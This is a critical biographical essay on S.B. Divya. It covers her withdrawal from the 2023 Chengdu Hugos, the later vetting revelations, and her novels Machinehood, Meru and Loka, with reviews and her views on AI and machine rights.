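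Other finalists shared her objections but stayed on the ballot. *PodCastle*, the fantasy podcast from the same company, was also up for best semiprozine. In *We Need to Talk About the Hugos…* (2023), its team condemned the persecution of the Uyghurs and the choice of Lukyanenko, and called Divya's statement "excellent." They stayed because they saw the Hugo as an honour from the fans who vote for it. They were also glad to see so many Chinese finalists, and felt that people outside China should speak up for fans who could not safely do so.

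John Wiswell, a finalist for his story "D.I.Y.," kept his nomination but refused to attend the convention, even online. He asked anyone who wanted to celebrate to donate to charities for Ukrainian refugees. Samantha Mills accepted a nomination for "Rabbit Test" but turned down a free trip to Chengdu because she did not want to become a face of local publicity. Others celebrated, including *Uncanny Magazine*, which had published Divya's novelette and called its own places on the ballot "PHENOMENAL news."

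Divya and the *PodCastle* team agreed about the abuses and about Chinese fans, but they disagreed about whether someone could accept the award without endorsing the convention that gave it. *PodCastle*'s position made sense as long as the ballot reflected what fans had voted for, but in January 2024 it became clear that the ballot did not.

On January 20 the organisers released the detailed nomination figures. They had ruled several popular choices "not eligible" without explanation, including R. F. Kuang's novel *Babel*, which had the third most nominations in its category. The following month Chris Barkley and Jason Sanford published internal e-mails in which the Hugo administrator, Dave McCarty, asked other North American organisers to flag anything politically sensitive from a Chinese point of view. Mills then renounced the Hugo she had won, pointing out that many leading Chinese nominees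 were also missing from the final ballot.

These revelations support Divya's decision to keep away from the awards more than they support her claim about the state. McCarty denied that anyone on his team had acted on government orders, and how much the Chinese organisers asked for the vetting, or even knew of it, is still disputed. The e-mails also mention only the awards for novels, fan writers and new writers, so they do not show whether anyone vetted the novelettes.

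The same figures ended speculation that many finalists had quietly joined Divya's protest. Only three other nominations were declined: those for Becky Chambers's *A Prayer for the Crown-Shy*, the artist Guo Jian and the film *Prey*. File 770 found no evidence that any of the three was declined in protest. Divya's place in the novelette category went to S. L. Huang's "Murder by Pixel."

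## The novels, and how engineering enters them

Saga Press published Divya's first novel, *Machinehood*, in March 2021. Her friends had been asking for years why she worked in AI but had never written a story about it. In 2018 she told The Astounding Analog Companion that she had yet to publish one, and that working on machine learning had made her more critical of AI stories than other people were.

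The novel grew out of a short story that never worked for her test readers, even after a workshop. Divya decided she had crammed too much into 30 pages. The AI seems to have been added later. She said on Embedded that the idea changed drastically as she developed it into a book, partly because AI and labor were on her mind in 2016 and 2017 and partly because her friends' question still had no answer. She said she needed 400 pages for everything she wanted to say on the subject.

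*Machinehood* was the first novel Divya finished. She spent several weeks inventing its technology and a decade-by-decade history leading up to 2095, but planned only the basic beats of the plot. The first draft was "a catastrophe of epic proportions," and she rewrote the whole book about three times using her agent's notes. Getting it ready for publishers took about two years.

### Work in 2095

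In the novel, big corporations have collapsed and most people live from one small job to the next. Swarms of tiny drones film everybody, and strangers tip them if they like what they see. Machines do most of the skilled work. People either supervise the machines, as "bot-nannies," or take pills to keep up: flow for concentration, zips for speed and buffs for strength. Other pills protect against engineered diseases, so nobody can stop taking them.

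The pills contain microscopic machines. Divya wanted a link between brains and computers that people would buy, ideally one they could swallow, because surgery is "pretty much the last thing you want to do," as she said in Cosmic Log's *‘Machinehood’ casts humanhood in a new light* (2021). She based the diseases on scientists' warnings that global warming would bring more pandemics. In her fictional history these start in the 2030s and 2040s, but COVID-19 began before the book was published.

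The machines of 2095 run on weak AI, software that is good at particular tasks but has no general intelligence. Divya's example is a chess program that plays superbly but can do little else. Strong AI, now more often called artificial general intelligence, could apply what it learns to many kinds of task, as people and animals do. Her characters call this "sentient AI" because she assumed the terminology would change by 2095.

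Welga Ramírez, a former special forces soldier, is a bodyguard for the wealthy "funders" who pay for new pills. An unknown group called the Machinehood kills her client and gives the world a week to stop making pills. People smash their bots, fearing that a strong AI has taken over. The US government suspects a North African caliphate and sends Welga, who has begun to have tremors, to investigate.

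Her sister-in-law Nithya, a biogeneticist in Chennai and her family's only earner, traces the tremors to zips and finds signs that the pill makers have hidden the danger. Nithya is also unexpectedly pregnant. She may lose her work because she cannot take flow while pregnant, but her Catholic husband opposes an abortion. The two women's searches lead to Josephine Lee, a former conscientious objector, and to a space station whose residents practise a future form of Buddhism. The Machinehood's fighters turn out to be part human and part machine.

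### The Machinehood's case

Extracts from the group's manifesto open many of the chapters, and Divya has put the full *Machinehood Manifesto* online. While writing it, she studied the *Communist Manifesto*, the UN's declaration of human rights, the Unabomber's manifesto and Donna Haraway's feminist essay "A Cyborg Manifesto," according to Jha's 2022 interview, *The Maximalist*.

The Machinehood argue first that humans cannot compete with machines forever. The pills that let people compete damage the body, and the competition pushes designers to build still better machines. The group also consider the machines slaves. People refuse rights to weak AIs because they lack general intelligence, but the Machinehood find that excuse suspiciously convenient for the owners. They argue that bots and software agents already surpass pets in many ways, and that keeping a worker in good repair does not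 make up for denying it independence, since slave owners kept their slaves healthy too.

Their conclusions appear in a seven-point list, which Divya also published separately in *Declaration of Rights*. Under this list, anything that senses its surroundings, follows non-linear rules and adapts those rules according to the results counts as intelligent. Intelligence is a spectrum, and every form of it deserves self-determination and the legal rights of a person. "No form of intelligence may own another." If a government refuses these rights, an intelligence may take them by any means necessary.

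This sets a very low standard for personhood. The pulse monitor that Divya helped invent at Masimo senses a finger, applies thresholds and adjusts its own filter, so it arguably qualifies as a person. The Machinehood describe intelligence as a matter of degree but give full rights to everything on the scale. They are also inconsistent, since they accept eating an animal that has lived naturally and dies a compassionate death near the end of its life.

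A deeper problem with the comparison to slavery is that slaves wanted to be free, whereas the Machinehood concede that nobody has given weak AIs that desire. They blame the designers for leaving it out and demand an upgrade for every machine that lacks it. But a machine that wants nothing does not obviously suffer from being owned, and installing the desire without its consent seems inconsistent with giving it self-determination.

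### Dystopia or plausible future

SF Encyclopedia calls the novel's 2095 dystopian, but Divya disagrees, as she did about *Runtime*. She told Embedded that the book shows a plausible path from the present, in which plenty of people live "good, solid, reasonably happy lives." She considers a realistic dystopia almost a contradiction, because a dystopia has to take something to an extreme.

Mond (2021), in *Ian Mond Reviews Machinehood by S.B. Divya*, agrees with Divya. He points out that the book has no totalitarian regime exploiting the damage done by climate change, and that Americans and Indians are about as free as they are now. Gautam Bhatia, in Strange Horizons, also sees no single chilling dystopia, but finds a series of "micro-dystopias" that together make life unappealing for most people.

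Much of this disagreement is about what "dystopia" means. If a dystopia needs a tyrant, *Machinehood* is not one, but it may well be one under a broader definition that includes any society clearly worse than the reader's own. Divya also argues that people would accept this way of life, judging by what they have accepted already, but that doesn't support her case, because the citizens of *Brave New World* accept theirs too.

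*An Unexamined Dystopia in “Machinehood”* (Chicago Review of Books, 2021) argues that the novel would be less troubling if it were more openly dystopian, or at least clearer about what its characters want to change. Calling the rich "funders" seems to assume that wealth creates jobs. The novel is about labor and automation but never mentions unions or welfare policy. Welga dreams of opening a restaurant where cooks take pills to keep pace with machines, and nobody in the book finds this horrible. She also wants the United States to invade a Muslim country whose ruler is unnamed.

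Divya later told Jha that society would need radical changes, such as free college or a universal basic income, to cope with new technology. Her comment strengthens the critic's point that the novel lacks such welfare policies.

The critic also complains that "protestor" simply means "terrorist" in the book, but this is overstated. In a passage that Bhatia quotes, one of the bodyguards defines protesting as "the art of agitating for your cause without causing real harm." The protesters want donations and the bodyguards want tips, and *Kirkus Reviews* says of *Machinehood*, "It's all theater." Still, these protesters use bombs and real guns, and the critic was writing after a year in which American police had met peaceful protests with force.

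The critic also objects that a book about machine rights has hardly any machine characters. They would have been hard to include, because an AI that could argue eloquently for its freedom would no longer be a weak AI, and the book's hard question is what people owe to machines that can't argue for themselves. But leaving them out means readers hear only humans and part-humans speaking on the machines' behalf.

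Other reviewers were more impressed. Publishers Weekly's 2020 review of *Machinehood* praises the rapid pace, the characters and the questions about human and AI labor rights, and predicts that readers "will be blown away." Bhatia mainly argues that the novel's philosophy and economics belong together, because the Machinehood want to erase the line between human and machine out of disgust at a world where people wreck their bodies for work. He is less convinced by some characters' Buddhist interpretation of this.

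Fran Wilde reviewed the book for NPR, in a piece that MPR News reprinted as *'Machinehood' upgrades Asimov's 3 laws of robotics* (2021). Isaac Asimov's 1942 laws require robots to protect and obey humans, and Wilde reads the manifesto as a replacement that gives respect to every intelligent being. "Upgrade" is almost too mild a word, since the Machinehood restrict the robots' owners instead of the robots. Wilde also admired the book's attention to the emotional lives of women in technology and wanted more of it for Josephine Lee.

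In *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews Machinehood by S.B. Divya* (2021), Wolfe traced the theme back to *R.U.R.*, the 1921 play about a robot revolt, but called the revolt in *Machinehood* the first machine uprising of the gig economy. He found little of the technology new, and the ending a bit idealistic. Several critics criticized the storytelling. Wolfe noticed some clichéd dialogue. Mond guessed the villain long before Welga did and thought the characters over-explained the plot. The Chicago critic found the first third overloaded with exposition. The book's admirers and detractors mostly agreed that its ideas are its main attraction.

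### Divya's own views on AI

The Machinehood go much further than Divya does, though she shares some of their starting points. She practises no religion but grew up with the philosophy behind Hinduism and Buddhism. On that view, a person can be reborn as something else, so a dog, a chicken or even a rock might hold an ancestor's soul, and people should treat everything with reverence. Divya extends this reverence to robots and software without asking anyone to believe in reincarnation. She contrasts it with the Western idea that humans are special and everything else is there for them to use. She also told Cosmic Log that she had been reading about Shinto, the Japanese tradition in which even a rock has value.

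One of Embedded's hosts mentioned that some owners of broken Roomba robot vacuums refuse a replacement because they are attached to their own. Divya thought this might be good, since people fond of a device will repair it instead of throwing it away. She compared such robots to pets, and added that a neural network that keeps learning will develop differently in every house. When the host worried that robots could crowd out human relationships, Divya answered that people have room in their hearts for both.

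But people own their pets, and the Machinehood would forbid that. The group also believes that machines can win their rights only by force, while Divya hopes that thinking about machine rights early will prevent a revolt.

Divya does not regard technology as good or bad overall. She told Jha that it is an effective tool but not a panacea. On Embedded she acknowledged that people can abuse it horribly, then listed clean water, clean energy, medicine and human connection among its benefits. She prefers to raise questions in her fiction and let readers decide which inventions they want, but she told Cosmic Log that she would "100%" take the novel's pills and wished she had its AI assistant.

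In March 2022 S.B. Divya expected personal assistants like the ones in *Machinehood* within 30 years, "maybe even much, much sooner." By 2026 the shorter estimate looked right, since ordinary AI assistants could hold a spoken conversation and carry out many computer tasks on their own. She also predicted that the singularity, a point at which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, would come in the 2030s or perhaps the 2040s, if it happens at all in the way the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes. (Kurzweil's praise for *Machinehood* appears on her website.) The novel is set about 50 years later, yet its AI is still weak. Either she had changed her mind since drafting it or, more likely, she chose weak AI because it made a better story about labor.

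Her later comments on AI are less well documented. The notes to ArchitectureTalk's *154. Alternative Futures with SB Divya* (May 2024) include a discussion of how abilities once considered uniquely human are passing to AI, but do not record her opinion. According to The Digital Speaker's *AI Ethics and Human Futures*, the host's write-up of a September 2024 business podcast, she urged organisations to be cautious with AI and warned that whole categories of jobs could disappear. The write-up reads like advice to executives and hardly quotes her, so it is a poor guide to what she said.

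### How far engineering shaped the fiction

Divya's accounts of how engineering influences her fiction seem hard to reconcile. In 2018 she said that her career "hasn't impacted my writing much." In 2020 she told eShe that she used a similar system for writing and technology: define a problem, break it into tasks, brainstorm, draft, debug and release. In 2022 she estimated that 80% of the AI in *Machinehood* came from personal knowledge and at most 20% from futurists' ideas.

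She was answering different questions. The 2018 interviewer had asked about her jobs, and she had not yet published any fiction about AI. In the same interview she said that her master's degree "helps greatly" in inventing technology. In 2020 she was describing how she works. The 2022 figure was a guess made in conversation and covers only the AI in one book, and her personal knowledge included research papers she had read as well as systems she had built. Her 2018 statement is still a little surprising, because she was already revising *Machinehood* when she made it. She was probably thinking of her published stories.

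The claim about method fits less well. Divya started without a proper plan and rewrote the whole book three times, which amounts to plenty of debugging but not to breaking the problem into manageable tasks.

Wolfe mentions Divya's evident knowledge of AI systems, and Horton (2023), in *Machinehood, by S. B. Divya*, says that her engineering experience comes through "in a good way." Both critics knew about her background, and she had joined Horton's book club for its discussion of the novel, so they may have been looking for signs of it. The novel itself is better evidence. Its machines are useful and adaptable without being conscious, and the makers of a medical product conceal its side effects. Divya would know both subjects well from her work on machine learning and medical devices.

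Divya told Purple Pencil Project that expertise makes it harder to let go of implausible details, though it also keeps knowledgeable readers from being thrown out of the story. She considers accuracy secondary to telling a good story.

### Meru and Loka

Divya spent three months outlining her next novel, *Meru*. She then needed only a light revision, followed by a moderate one after her editor read it. This process was much closer to the system she had described to eShe.

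The book came out in February 2023 and takes place more than a thousand years from now. Some humans have used genetic engineering to evolve into alloys, who come in many shapes and mostly live in the vacuum of space. After ordinary humans ruined Earth and damaged Mars, the alloys confined them to Earth. Five centuries later, they still live there in a society that treats ambition as a disorder. Jayanthi, a human raised by alloys, wants to prove that her species can live on a newly discovered planet, Meru, without altering it. Her pilot, Vaha, carries her there inside a special organ in zir body. They fall in love, which their society forbids, while opponents of human space travel sabotage the experiment.

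Divya loosely based the romance on the story of Nala and Damayanti, a couple in the Hindu epic the *Mahabharata* who are separated and later reunited. She told JeanBookNerd (2023) that she gave Vaha some of the pressure to "fulfill my potential" that she had felt growing up. She gave Jayanthi sickle cell disease because she wanted a chronically ill heroine who could still have adventures.

Jayanthi's sickle cell disease also gets her the mission, because it supposedly helps her tolerate Meru's oxygen-rich air. Red blood cells with the sickle mutation lose their shape when they are short of oxygen, so the richer air might well suit her better than Earth's. It is less clear why she would do better there than a healthy person.

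In this world even planets count as beings that deserve respect. The idea comes from panpsychism, the theory that consciousness is a basic property of the universe, like mass. Divya writes in *The Big Idea* that she discovered it through a podcast with the philosopher Philip Goff and was fascinated at once. But she does not seem to believe it, since she said on ArchitectureTalk that, based on present knowledge, consciousness emerges from how brains are structured and interact with their surroundings. She asks how a society would behave if panpsychism were true, much as she did with the Machinehood's beliefs.

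Armstrong (2023), in *A Different Kind of Speculative Future*, recommended *Meru* for the alloys and for a hopeful future that does not depend on endless growth. Greg L Johnson replied in the comments that the ideas get little attention until near the end, and that the lovers have "the emotional maturity of sixteen year olds." He admitted that most readers seemed to like the book more than he did. Kirkus Reviews (2022) falls between the two, calling the novel "sometimes slow-moving but ultimately rewarding" and complaining that all the explanation can distance readers from the characters. Divya's website quotes the Kirkus review but omits that complaint, joining the praise on either side with "[and]."

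*Loka* followed in August 2024. Akshaya, the daughter of Jayanthi and Vaha, has a body designed for Meru but would rather live on Earth. Her mother agrees to let her choose if she and her best friend, Somya, can circle the globe using only human-era technology. Divya described the novel on I Should Be Writing's *Navigating WorldCon and Writing Challenges with SB Divya* (2024) as "around the world in 80 days if Greta Thunberg was the protagonist." It is a smaller and more personal story than *Meru*. Publishers Weekly's *Loka* (2024) called it warmhearted, recommended it to teenagers as well as adults, and saw both Divya's engineering and her illness in it. Divya has mentioned only the illness, saying that it made *Loka* hard to finish and that Akshaya also has a debilitating condition.

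### Since Loka

Divya told Purple Pencil Project that her health had slowed her down and that she could no longer write as many short stories. Her story "Artistic Encounters of a Monumental Nature" appeared in June 2024 and was her first publication in *Clarkesworld Magazine*. That August she was on the program of the Glasgow Worldcon and planned to appear on a panel on each of four days. She had refused to take part in the previous Worldcon, in Chengdu, a year earlier. She also announced two events in Southern California for October.

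Divya was to receive the Sushila Devi Award for *Loka* at the 2026 Bhopal Literature Festival, according to Millennium Post's *Author S.B. Divya wins 2025 Sushila Devi Award*. In her December 2025 biography, Divya calls the Alloy Era a duology, so she apparently plans no third book. She "writes as much as her health allows" and is a founding board member of Ansyme, a nonprofit that promotes research on the lower nervous system and its medical uses.
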